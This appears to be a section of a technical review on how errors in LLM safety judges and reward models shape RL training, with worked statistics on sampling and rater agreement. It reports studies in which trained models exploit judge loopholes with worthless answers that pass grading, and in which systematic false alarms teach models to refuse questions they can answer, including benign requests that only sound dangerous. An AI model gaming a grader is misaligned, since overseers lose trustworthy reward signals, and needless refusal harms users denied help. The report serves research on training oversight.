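The paper's most relevant experiment breaks the assumptions of its theory. The false-alarm rate was set at 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, with a miss rate of 20% for all of them. The same answer always received the same verdict. J was positive for both groups of formats, at 0.75 and 0.35, but training without a correction lowered a small model's average score on mathematics tests from 20.3% to 17.6%. With the corrections, the scores were 31.2% and 31.9%. Because the theory doesn't cover this case, the improvement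 is an experimental finding about one small model. But the result without correction shows that when errors follow a pattern, training can lower a model's performance even if J is positive on each slice.

### Twelve verdicts and a lost category

The clearest evidence on systematic errors comes from Yue and Vance (2026), *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. In 814 runs, they trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. The graders included answer keys, several language-model judges, and artificial graders whose errors the researchers placed by hand.

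Each judge returned the probability that an answer was correct. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the judges accepted many wrong answers, and the trained models hardly ever learned to abstain. The researchers therefore raised the thresholds. In the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

In that setting, training with a Qwen judge made Llama-3.1-8B stop naming the capitals of former states such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. Before training, Llama correctly answered 187 of 270 test questions about these capitals. Afterwards it answered "I don't know" to 98% of those 187, though it still named nearly all the capitals of present-day countries. None of the test questions had appeared in training, and only 17 of the 750 training questions asked about a former state's capital. Llama had answered 12 of those 17 correctly, but the judge had rejected 11 of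 the 12 correct answers.

The judge gave "Rome" a 96% probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but the strict threshold required more than 98%.

To check that the twelve verdicts were the cause, Yue and Vance built a grader that copied a judge's rejections on the training questions, then varied only its verdicts on those twelve answers. In a lenient setting, where the grader accepted about as many answers as the answer key did, Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals it knew when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when the grader rejected all twelve. Each figure averages three runs, which ranged from 0% to 13% and from 79% to 100%, respectively. In the strict setting, refusals rose from 31% with none of the twelve rejected to 85% with four rejected and 97% with all twelve rejected.

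Twelve verdicts out of 750 can change overall agreement by at most 1.6 percentage points. The loss is also barely visible in the trained models' overall results. In the lenient setting, Llama abstained on 8% of other new questions when the grader had accepted the twelve answers and on 6% when it had rejected them. The average reward, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell only from 74.1 to 71.4.

Where the errors fell mattered more than how many there were. Yue and Vance compared the judges with a grader that rejected correct answers at random. In the lenient setting, Llama models trained with the Qwen and Mistral judges refused an average of 42% and 38% of the former-state capitals they had known, though individual runs ranged from 10% to 68%. Models trained with equally strict random rejections refused 4–5%. In the strictest setting, models trained with judges refused about as many known answers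 per 100 new questions (25.5) as models trained with random rejections (26.6), but the judges had concentrated the refusals in certain categories.

Llama could also still name most of the former-state capitals it had refused to give. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got about 95% of them right.

Training with a jury didn't help. When the researchers used the majority vote of five judges, set to accept 35% of answers, the two models refused 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. The jury classified answers more accurately than its members did, but the judges shared their errors, much like the safety judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. When one rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three compared usually rejected it too. A looser jury would have rejected fewer of the twelve answers, but the researchers didn't train with one.

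The reward for abstaining explains part of the effect. In the strict setting, the judges accepted between 13% and 45% of correct answers about former states, so the average reward for a correct answer was lower than the 0.5 for "I don't know". They accepted 54% to 92% of correct answers about present-day states, so the average reward for those was higher than 0.5. A difference of degree in how often the judge rejects correct answers can therefore become a nearly all-or-nothing difference in how often the trained model refuses. The OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. After training on that judge's verdicts, Llama refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day states.

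This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama refused 85% of the capitals when the grader had rejected only four of the twelve. Average rewards also did not predict the differences between judges.

The researchers found a second lost category, questions of the form "In what country is X?". On new questions of this kind that Llama reliably answered correctly before training, models trained with strict judges refused 83%. Models trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

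### Whether wrongly rewarded answers spread too

A wrongly rejected answer corresponds to a false alarm in a safety judge. For safety, it matters more whether misses spread in the same way. Yue and Vance measured spread by dividing an error's effect on new questions by its effect on the training questions.

| Error by the grader | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
|---|---|
| Rewarding wrong answers chosen by an arbitrary rule | 1% |
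| Rewarding wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Rewarding wrong answers that all the judges reward | 26% |
| A strict judge's own rejections of correct answers | 17–27% |
| Rewarding long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejecting correct answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

When a single wrong answer earned a reward, the model mostly repeated it only on the same question, because it had memorised the answer. But wrongly rewarded answers spread to other questions when they had a visible feature in common, such as their length. In one extreme run with a smaller model and no KL penalty, the model answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

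The researchers had expected wrong rejections to spread more than wrong acceptances, but a direct test found no clear difference (0.04 on this scale, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.27). The spread depended on whether the model could recognise the pattern. However, they didn't run the reverse of the main experiment, which would have had a grader wrongly accept a dozen answers of one kind and then checked for that kind of error on new questions.

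### What carries over to safety training

The study covers short factual answers. The researchers tried to extend it to refusals of harmful requests but failed. They had two untrained models answer 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests in ten categories, and two judges scored the answers. The judges' wrong rejections of harmless answers weren't concentrated in particular categories, so the task couldn't test the effect, and the researchers didn't train a model on it.

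Other safety judges do have the first ingredient, errors concentrated in recognisable kinds of case. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found a weakness on self-harm, and Lin and colleagues found false alarms on one kind of refusal.

The rest is inference. If a judge flags most of the acceptable replies about a sensitive topic, such as medicines, a model trained on its verdicts would probably learn to refuse the whole topic, including questions it could answer safely. If a judge passes harmful material in a recognisable style, the results on long answers suggest that a model could learn the style from some requests and use it on others, but none of these studies has shown this with harmful content.

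The effect may be stronger or weaker in practice, depending on the KL penalty. All the main runs used one, which kept the trained models close to the originals. In the few runs without it, 22% to 94% of the answers to new questions changed, compared with 8% to 17% with it.

### Which errors the trained model finds first

A judge's miss matters to training only if the trained model writes the kind of response that the judge misses. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, call the combination exposure:

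exposure = how often the model produces a pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

The expected number of wrong rewards a pattern receives per step at the start of training is the number of responses per step, times the share of responses containing the pattern, times the judge's miss rate on it. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of responses and that the judge misses 30% of the time produces about three wrong rewards per step. A pattern that the judge misses 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.5% of responses produces about one. The model being trained should therefore learn the more frequent pattern sooner, even though the judge's miss rate on it is lower.

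The researchers tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, mathematics problems and seven judges. They used 14 known types of worthless answer that can fool judges, such as a bare claim that the answer is correct. They first trained the model on examples that contained these patterns at different rates, so that the most common pattern wasn't always the one that best fooled the judge. They then ran GRPO with the judge as the only reward and recorded when a pattern's share of wrong but accepted outputs had risen by at least five percentage points in two checks in a row.

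The model exploited the judge's errors in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest miss rate in only 6 of these runs and was the most common in only 2.

Lyu and colleagues also compared how well different measurements separated exploited from unexploited patterns across 24 of the runs. They used AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than a randomly chosen unexploited one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

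| Measurement before training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| Judge's miss rate on the pattern | 0.937 |
| How often the model produces the pattern | 0.847 |
| Judge's overall accuracy (lower accuracy taken as higher risk) | 0.379 |

The comparison puts overall accuracy at a slight disadvantage, because it is the same for every pattern in a run and so can't be used to predict which pattern the model will exploit. But an uninformative measurement would score about 0.5, and a score of 0.379 means that exploitation was more common with the more accurate judges. When two related judges were compared on hard problems, the model exploited the one with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs and the one with 93.3% accuracy in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted one of the worthless patterns on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other judge.

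The miss rate alone did nearly as well as exposure by AUROC, so the better evidence for exposure comes from runs in which the two disagreed. In six further runs, the researchers used only two patterns at a time, chosen so that exposure predicted a different one than the miss rate or the frequency did. They recorded their predictions before training, and exposure identified the first exploited pattern in all six. In four other runs, they blocked one pattern by rule, as a developer might after finding a flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the next exploited pattern in three of these runs, and the miss rate in none.

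The failed prediction points to a limitation of the formula. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of the model's ordinary responses, so the pattern's reward was barely above average. Reinforcement learning makes a pattern more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the other responses to the same prompt.

### Why hard prompts matter

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the untrained model solved in one or two of eight attempts. None occurred on easy problems, which it solved in five to seven, even for patterns with high exposure.

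The reason is probably the division by the standard deviation in GRPO. If a share q of the eight responses in a group passes, the advantage of each passing response is

√(7 × (1 − q) / (8 × q))

A passing response has an advantage of about 2.5 when it is the only one of eight to pass, and about 0.5 when six pass. A wrong answer that the judge passes is therefore reinforced much more strongly when the other responses fail. Lyu and colleagues report that this reinforcement, averaged over the early steps, was about 2.6 times as strong on their hard problems as on their easy ones. The two sets of problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain all of the gap.

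In safety training, a prompt is hard in this sense if the judge flags nearly everything the model writes for it. Suppose a model gives eight harmful answers to a harmful request. If the judge flags all eight, the group gives no signal. If it misses one, training reinforces only that answer, with an advantage of 2.5. Similarly, if a model writes eight acceptable responses and the judge raises a false alarm on one, training discourages that response with an advantage of −2.5. Lee and colleagues found that groups with equal scores can be very common. Isolated errors like these could therefore supply a noticeable part of what a model learns.

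The experiments on exposure were limited to one small model, short training runs and patterns that the researchers already knew about. The model also had to learn the patterns in the first stage of training, where they made up about a quarter of the examples in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the six two-pattern runs. Without that stage, only 19 of 174,760 responses contained any of the patterns, and no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. A larger model might find patterns that nobody had thought to measure.

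Exposure also changes as the model changes. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the second pattern later replaced the first, although its exposure before training had been low. Once most responses in a group used the first pattern, only a pattern that the judge accepted even more often could gain on it. Measurements taken before training can therefore help a developer decide whether to start using a judge, but they don't cover the responses that the model will write later.

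## Choosing slices and sampling responses to label

A judge's error rates depend on the responses it evaluates, so before labeling starts, a developer has to decide which kinds of case need separate error rates and where to find enough responses of each kind.

Random selection is still the usual method, as Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) note in *Metric Match*. Their alternative draws several random subsets and keeps the one where the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them on the whole pool. This reduced the average error of the estimate by 18.7%. But both methods estimate a single figure for the whole pool. If 1% of the pool concerns self-harm, 500 random responses will include only about five on that topic.

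### Which slices to define

Harm categories are the natural starting point, because a judge can be much weaker on one than on another, as Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found with self-harm. Severity needs its own slices because each category mixes minor and serious cases. Advice on shoplifting and instructions for making a nerve agent could both count as help with crime, but missing a single case of the second could lead to deaths. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) studied coding agents that exceed their instructions. One of their judges uses separate scales to rate how far the agent went beyond what the user had authorised and how serious the effects of the unauthorised actions were.

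Language can matter as much as category. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares judges by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of harmful cases a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct. WildGuard scored 74.5 on English responses and 44.4 on Arabic ones. On a separate set of requests, it scored 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. Llama Guard 3 scored 69.7 on the same English responses and 62.6 on the Arabic ones, so one judge's weak languages don't reliably predict another's.

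The sample also needs slices for different request styles, because people disguise harmful requests as fiction, role play or technical questions, and the responses change with the disguise.

The compliance scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety* has three levels between explicit refusal and full compliance: indirect refusal, partial compliance with caveats, and compliance with reservations. Responses at these levels are probably the hardest to judge, so a labelled set that contains only explicit refusals and full compliance will make the judge look more accurate than it is.

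A developer can't measure every combination. Ten harm categories, three levels of severity, five languages, four request styles and three types of response make 1,800 cells, and 20 labels in each would take 36,000 labels. It's more practical to measure each division separately and add a few combinations that seem especially risky, such as self-harm in a language that the judge handles badly. Some slices will need extra samples. When the Qwen Team built a test set with labels for each harm category, two existing datasets didn't cover every category well enough, so the team added samples from a third.

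### Harmless requests that look harmful

Some slices should contain requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. If the judge flags helpful answers, the trained model learns to refuse such requests.

These requests need their own false-alarm rate because a combined refusal rate can hide wrong refusals among a much larger number of correct ones. For example, the Qwen Team's model learned to refuse nearly everything. Even if it refused all 2,000 harmful requests in its test set, its overall refusal rate means it must also have refused about 135 of the 210 benign ones, or nearly two thirds.

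### When nearly every response is a refusal

The base-rate problem can also occur within a slice of harmful requests, because the slice may contain very few harmful responses. Suppose a model refuses 960 of 1,000 requests for help with building weapons and gives harmful help in the other 40. A random sample of 100 of these responses would contain only about four harmful ones.

The developer therefore has to look for harmful responses, not just responses to harmful requests. People have to read responses to identify the harmful ones, but software can first set aside most of the refusals. On WildGuardTest, one version of Qwen3Guard found 98.4% of the refusals, but only 83.3% of the responses it marked as refusals were refusals. Discarding everything it marked would therefore remove some responses that complied. It's better to label a small sample of the apparent refusals and a much larger share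 of the rest.

Requests that produce a mixture of verdicts should get extra labels, because the model being trained learns nothing from a group of responses with equal scores. The Qwen Team used a similar filter to choose training data, dropping requests for which all eight of their model's responses were safe or all eight were unsafe.

### Whose responses to label

The labelled responses should come from the model the developer intends to train. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that a judge's accuracy depends on which model wrote the responses, and accuracy can change even when only that model's setup differs. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to judge pairs of responses to 855 requests, where one response in each pair was written with access to stored memories and the other without.

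| | Harmful responses the judge passed | Acceptable responses the judge flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 4 of 83 (4.8%) | 35 of 772 (4.5%) |
| With memory | 2 of 177 (1.1%) | 112 of 678 (16.5%) |

A developer who checked this judge only on responses written without memory would have underestimated its false-alarm rate by a factor of more than three.

Training also changes the model, so the developer needs responses from later checkpoints, the versions saved during training. A short trial run with the judge reward can produce some before the full run starts. Treating each checkpoint as a slice shows whether the judge's miss rate rises as training continues. In the full run, the judge scores every response, so the developer can save the responses with their scores and have people label a sample at regular intervals.

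When the pool contains responses from several models, sampling the same number from each keeps the model with the most responses from dominating. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sampled this way in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* to check judges of scientific formulas. They also spread the sample across the judges' grades and hid those grades from the human experts. They note that the resulting agreement between judges and experts applies to their sample, not to the natural mix of cases.

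### Fixed quotas and weights

Stratified sampling divides a pool into groups that don't overlap, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Slices can overlap, so responses that are both in Arabic and about self-harm need either their own stratum or a rule that assigns each one to the Arabic stratum or the self-harm stratum.

Suppose a pool holds 500,000 responses in three strata, and the developer can pay for 600 labels. The table shows three ways to divide the labels among the strata. The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the true figure by chance.

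| | Responses | Judge is wrong on | Proportional quotas | Equal quotas | Size × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary topics | 450,000 | 2% | 540 | 200 | 475 |
| Medicines | 40,000 | 10% | 48 | 200 | 90 |
| Self-harm | 10,000 | 30% | 12 | 200 | 35 |
| Standard error, whole pool | | | 0.70 points | 0.91 points | 0.65 points |
| Standard error, self-harm | | | 13.2 points | 3.2 points | 7.7 points |

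The judge is wrong on 3.2% of the whole pool. With equal quotas, however, it would be wrong on about 14% of the labelled responses, because self-harm makes up a third of the labels and only 2% of the pool. To restore the true proportions, the developer multiplies each stratum's error rate by the stratum's share of the pool and adds the results:

0.90 × 2% + 0.08 × 10% + 0.02 × 30% = 3.2%

The last column uses Neyman allocation, which gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of what the labels measure. If the judge is wrong on a share e of a stratum's responses, that standard deviation is √(e × (1 − e)), which is largest when e is 50%. A stratum therefore gets more labels if it is large or if the judge's error rate in it is close to 50%. This gives the smallest standard error for the whole pool, but it leaves only 35 labels for self-harm. Equal quotas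 are much better for getting a reliable figure on self-harm itself.

A developer should report results for each safety-critical slice separately. The weighted total helps estimate how many wrong rewards a run will produce, but like overall agreement, it can hide errors in a small slice.

Neyman's rule also requires the error rates the developer is trying to find. One solution is to label a small pilot sample and use it to set the quotas. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is worth the extra work in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*. They used three sets of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems, and estimated average human verdicts rather than miss rates. Their reference method sorted the responses into ten bins by automatic score, labelled responses from each bin in proportion to its size, and weighted the human averages.

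This simple method was hard to improve on. Using the scores again to correct the estimate reduced the mean squared error by at most 1.00–5.27% in the main comparisons. Unequal quotas sometimes helped more, but they made the estimate worse when human labels varied among responses the judge had scored confidently, because those bins then got too few labels. Cautious adjustments based on a pilot reduced the error for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight comparisons on human preferences.

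Reusing the pilot's labels in the final estimate can bias it. If a stratum's pilot sample contains too few errors by chance, the stratum gets few further labels and its estimated error rate stays too low. If the sample contains too many, the stratum gets more labels, which pull the estimate back towards the truth. On average, the judge therefore looks better than it is. For the 19 systems, Liu and colleagues found that intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 88% to 94% of the time. Leaving the pilot labels out of the final estimate avoids this bias but raises the total labeling cost.

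### Why a judge's flags can't reveal its misses

One option is to label only the responses that a judge has flagged, since most of the harmful ones should be among them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did this. One of its attack methods tried up to 10,000 versions of a single request, and most attempts ended in refusals or irrelevant text. The paper ran a judge called StrongREJECT on every response and had people label only those that scored above 0.5. Labelling the others would have used up the budget on obvious refusals.

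This selection works for studying false alarms, but it can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT passed, because people never saw the responses it passed. The miss rates of the other judges in the study also leave out every harmful response that StrongREJECT missed, so a harmful response that every judge missed would never be counted.

For a worked example, take 100,000 responses, of which 2,000 are harmful.

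| | Harmful | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Judge passes | 500 | 97,500 | 98,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The miss rate is 500 out of 2,000 harmful responses, or 25%. A developer who labels only the 2,000 flagged responses learns that three quarters of the flags are correct. That result would be the same whether the judge had passed no harmful responses or 5,000.

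*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects reported attack success rates by multiplying them by the share of flags that are correct. Here that would give 2% × 75% = 1.5%, although 2% of the responses are harmful. The result is too low because the correction removes false alarms without adding the harmful responses the judge missed.

### Finding misses among the passed responses

To measure misses, people have to label some of the responses that the judge passed. If they label 1,000 of the 98,000 at random, they can expect to find about five harmful ones, each representing 98 responses in the pool. Finding two would suggest a miss rate of 12%, while finding eight would suggest 34%, and about one in four random samples of 1,000 would be at least that far off. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), a paper on evaluating machine-learning systems, describes random sampling as inefficient in this way whenever one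 class is extremely rare, and recommends sampling the informative cases more heavily.

The developer can use the judge's own scores to do this. Suppose 3,000 of the passed responses had borderline scores and 400 of these are harmful, while the other 95,000 had confident scores and only 100 are harmful. Because the judge has already scored every response, the developer can sort them by score and then choose which ones people should label. Statisticians call this two-phase sampling.

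| How people label 1,000 passed responses | Harmful responses found, on average | Standard error of the estimated number of misses |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5 | about 220 |
| 500 borderline, 500 confident | 67 | about 145 |
| 250 borderline, 750 confident | 34 | about 130 |

The even split finds 13 times as many harmful responses as random sampling, so it is the best choice for a developer who wants to study what the judge gets wrong. The last row is close to Neyman's rule and gives the most accurate estimate of the total, even though 750 of its labels find less than one harmful response on average. The confident stratum is so large that a few harmful responses in it can change the total considerably.

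To estimate the miss rate, let N be the number of responses in a stratum, n the number that people labelled and x the number they labelled harmful:

estimated harmful responses in a stratum = N × x / n

miss rate = estimated harmful among passed ÷ (estimated harmful among passed + estimated harmful among flagged)

Suppose people label 400 of the 2,000 flagged responses and find 300 harmful, which gives an estimate of 1,500 harmful responses among those flagged (2,000 × 300 / 400). They also label 500 borderline passes and find 67 harmful (3,000 × 67 / 500 = 402), and 500 confident passes and find one harmful (95,000 × 1 / 500 = 190). The estimated miss rate is 592 out of 2,092, or 28%. Without the weights, it would be 68 out of 368, or 18%. If people had labelled all 2,000 flagged responses, the unweighted rate would have been 4% with the same judge.

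The estimate depends heavily on the one harmful response found among the confident passes. Without it the estimate would be 21%, and with a second one it would be 34%. A sample of 500 confident passes would contain no harmful response more than half the time, so the developer also needs an upper bound on the miss rate.

Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, used this kind of design to check a judge that decides whether a model has correctly described its own hidden behaviour. They divided the responses by experimental setting, method and verdict, and drew up to seven from each of 32 strata. The raters didn't see the verdicts. Because these quotas over-represented rare cases, accuracy on the sample would mostly have reflected the quotas, so the researchers didn't report it. They estimated the true rate of positive cases as

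j × q⁺ + (1 − j) × q⁻

where j is the share of all responses that the judge marked positive, q⁺ is the share of those that raters confirmed, and q⁻ is the share of the judge's negatives that raters considered positive. In the example of 100,000 responses, this gives 2% × 75% + 98% × 0.51% = 1.5% + 0.5% = 2%. The second term is the part that a developer never sees by labelling flags alone.

The weights don't make up for a very small sample. Lim and Neo had an annotator label ten cases for each of three judges: four that the judge had flagged, three that it had passed and three borderline ones. The weighted miss rate was zero for all three judges. But if 10% of a judge's clear passes had been missed violations, a random sample of three would have contained none of them 73% of the time. Lim and Neo describe the check as a way to detect serious problems, not as a precise measurement.

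Sorting by the judge's own score can also hide its confident errors, such as those Jev made on some harmful responses, because they would fall in the large, thinly sampled stratum. A different signal, such as a second judge, a keyword search or user complaints, can help find them. Lim and Neo counted a case as borderline if the judge marked it as a tough decision or if a second, broader judge gave it a score of at least 4 out of 10.

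The number of strata and their boundaries also matter. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses by the judge's confidence, divides them into equal-sized strata, and estimates the judge's error rates separately in each. With ten such strata, the 98,000 passed responses would be split into groups of 9,800, and one group would combine the 3,000 borderline responses with 6,800 confident ones. When harmful responses are this rare, a smaller stratum for the borderline responses is more efficient than equal-sized strata.

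Instead of using fixed strata, the developer can give every response its own nonzero probability of selection and weight each label by one divided by that probability. A sampled response that had a 1-in-190 chance of selection then counts as 190 responses. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) uses a judge's scores to set these probabilities and proves that the resulting estimates of totals and trends are unbiased however bad the judge is. A poor judge does make the estimates less precise, because people end up labeling the wrong cases. The estimated miss rate is a ratio of two such totals, so it is only approximately unbiased in small samples.

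### Slices found after looking at the data

Developers won't think of every weakness in advance, and few would have predicted the one that *"You" Is Not Toxic* reports. Claude Haiku labelled 1.25 million news comments for toxicity. Among comments that human raters considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more second-person words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Replies deep in a thread address other people more often, so Haiku's labels made toxicity appear to rise with depth, although the human labels showed a slight fall.

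Reading the judge's errors and looking for shared features is a good way to find such patterns, but it also produces false ones. Suppose a judge's true miss rate on harmful responses is 10% in every slice, and a developer examines 40 slices with 25 harmful responses in each. Because there are so many slices, there is a 74% chance that the judge will miss at least six of the 25 in at least one of them, giving that slice an apparent miss rate of 24% or more.

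To check whether the first result was luck, the developer writes down the definition of the suspicious slice, collects human labels for new responses that fit it, and calculates the miss rate from those alone. If it was luck, the judge should miss about ten of 100 new harmful responses. A developer who can't collect more labels later can split the original labels in half at the start, search for patterns in one half, and test them on the other.

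The new responses should be the kind the judge will score in training. Haiku also flagged "you" too often on Reddit, Gab and Wikipedia talk pages, but not in dialogues with chatbots.

### Testing a style by rewriting responses

Two slices usually differ in several ways at once, so a higher miss rate in one of them doesn't show what causes it. Rewriting the text to change only one feature can isolate that feature's effect. Yue and Vance changed "you" to the third person, left the rest of each comment alone and had Haiku label the comments again. The false rise in toxicity shrank by two thirds.

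*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a systematic test for reward models. The test uses pairs of responses to the same request, where one response is known to be better. The reward model scores both, and the difference between the scores gives its confidence in the better response. A difference of 0 means 50% confidence, and a difference of 2 means 88%.

The test applies ten kinds of change to these pairs. Five affect the request: extra formatting for emphasis, odd spacing around punctuation, a random username, a random web link and typing errors. The other five affect the responses: synonyms, greater length, Markdown formatting, translation, and translation combined with greater length and formatting. For each pair, the researchers subtract the confidence after the change from the confidence before it. The effect size is the average drop divided by the standard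 deviation of the drops.

To find out whether a drop could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly flip the signs of the paired differences at random and recalculate the result. If the change had no systematic effect, gains and losses would be equally likely, and the real result would look like the random ones. Ten tests per model would produce some false discoveries, so they also apply a correction that limits the expected share of discoveries that are false.

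In an audit of 26 reward models, 22 lost a significant amount of confidence on general chat under at least one change, and 15 did so under changes of both kinds, according to the paper's results table. (The figure for both kinds is 21 in the text.) Translation affected all 22. The models were more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

Zang and colleagues then chose five reward models with low risk in the audit and five with high risk. They used each one to train two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one on clean data and one on data with the same kinds of change, and GPT-5 compared the results. The copy trained on changed data tended to do worse against the other when the reward model's risk was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.881. This is good evidence that the weaknesses matter in training, although it covers only ten reward models and tests general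 conversation, not safety.

*Reward Auditor* measures confidence in a comparison between two responses, so it doesn't give a miss rate. A developer can run a similar test on a judge that passes or flags single responses. The developer rewrites responses that people have labelled harmful in a different style, asks people to confirm that the new versions are still harmful, as Eiras and colleagues did, and runs the judge on both versions. If the style made no difference, changes from flag to pass would be about as common as changes from pass to flag. If 12 verdicts changed, chance alone would make at least 11 of them go from flag to pass only about 0.3% of the time.

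## How human disagreement limits what can be measured

People misread responses, overlook details and interpret the same rule differently, so some of a judge's apparent errors are errors in the labels. The error rates so far don't account for this, because they count every disagreement with the human label as the judge's error.

### What agreement between people caps

Suppose two people label the same responses as harmful or acceptable, and each is wrong 12% of the time, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

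0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.79

A judge that never errs agrees with one of these people whenever that person is right, which is 88% of the time. In this example, a judge can therefore agree with a person up to 88% of the time, even though two people agree with each other only 79% of the time.

A developer can usually measure how often raters agree but not how often they err. If two raters have the same error rate e, below 50%, and agree on a share a of the responses, reversing the calculation gives

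e = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2

Suppose two people label each response as safe or unsafe, and they make errors independently and at the same rate. If they agree 90% of the time, each mislabels about 5% of responses, and a perfect judge would agree with either of them 95% of the time. If they agree 70% of the time, each mislabels about 18%, and the perfect judge's agreement falls to 82%.

A judge can agree with human raters as often as they agree with each other and still make serious errors. If a judge agrees 79% of the time with a rater who mislabels 12% of responses, and their errors are independent, then the judge also mislabels 12%. Those errors could include most of the harmful responses.

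In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) trained a safety classifier to describe what a user wanted before deciding whether the request was harmful. Part of the reward came from a judge that compared each description with one written by a person. They checked this judge on 100 cases. Two people agreed with each other 80% of the time, and the judge agreed with the more expert of the two 74% of the time. If all the errors were independent and the two people equally reliable, each person was wrong on about 11% of cases and the judge on about 19%, and even a perfect judge would have agreed with the expert only 89% of the time. With only 100 cases, however, the six-point gap between the judge's agreement rate and the human one could easily be chance.

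A judge can also be closer to the consensus than most of the people who form it. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) used 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 112 people. GPT-4's safe-or-unsafe ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the share of raters who called a conversation unsafe, higher than the correlation for about 81% of the individual raters.

### When people make the same mistake

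The ceiling of 88% depends on raters making their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that a tenth of the responses give dangerous advice in a calm, clinical tone, and every rater labels them safe. On the other responses, each rater errs independently 5% of the time. The table compares a perfect judge with one that also labels the calm, dangerous responses safe but makes no other mistakes.

| | Agreement with one rater | Agreement with the majority of three raters |
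|---|---|---|
| Another rater | 91% | 95% |
| Perfect judge | 86% | 89% |
| Judge that shares the raters' mistake | 96% | 99% |

The perfect judge now agrees with people less often than they agree with each other, and the worse judge scores higher on both measures. A majority vote removes most of the scattered errors in the human labels but leaves the shared ones, so the worse judge looks almost flawless.

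Movva and colleagues found that GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most raters called unsafe. In 17 of these, the user had asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and the chatbot had given an innocuous reply. GPT-4 also rated 21 conversations unsafe that most raters called safe, and 15 of these involved a biased statement that the chatbot either made or failed to condemn.

More raters wouldn't settle these differences, since each conversation already had 112. The raters may have been wrong about the advice, or they may have been applying a stricter standard than GPT-4. Determining which explanation is right requires the content rules, but the full instructions to raters weren't published.

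### How often experts agree

OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 responses involving serious mental health situations. The clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. If their errors were independent, a perfect judge would agree with a single clinician on 82–87% of responses. OpenAI's automated evaluations rated its new model 91% compliant on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Checking the individual verdicts behind that figure would require several clinicians per response, because one clinician's label is too unreliable.

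In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five questions, such as whether the chatbot noticed a risk of suicide and whether it guided the user to human care. The clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A GPT-4o judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was higher, at 0.81.

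That doesn't mean the judge was better than the clinicians, because a consensus of three people contains fewer individual slips than one person's ratings and is easier to agree with. When the researchers added the judge as a fourth rater to the individual clinicians, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as without it. Each of these estimates is uncertain by about 0.06 either way. The judge also scored 0.80 against the one psychologist on each panel, but this adds little evidence because the psychologist differed from the consensus on only 7 of the 450 ratings.

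Any two clinicians gave different ratings 17% of the time. All three agreed on about 75% of the ratings, and the paper's statement that clinicians disagreed 25% of the time refers to the rest. The disagreements were often large. The most common, in 27.5% of the disagreeing pairs, was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm". The scoring rules probably contribute to this, since one serious fault, such as never asking about suicidal thoughts when there are signs of risk, is enough for the worst rating. A clinician who overlooks a single sentence can therefore give a rating at the opposite end of the scale from a colleague's.

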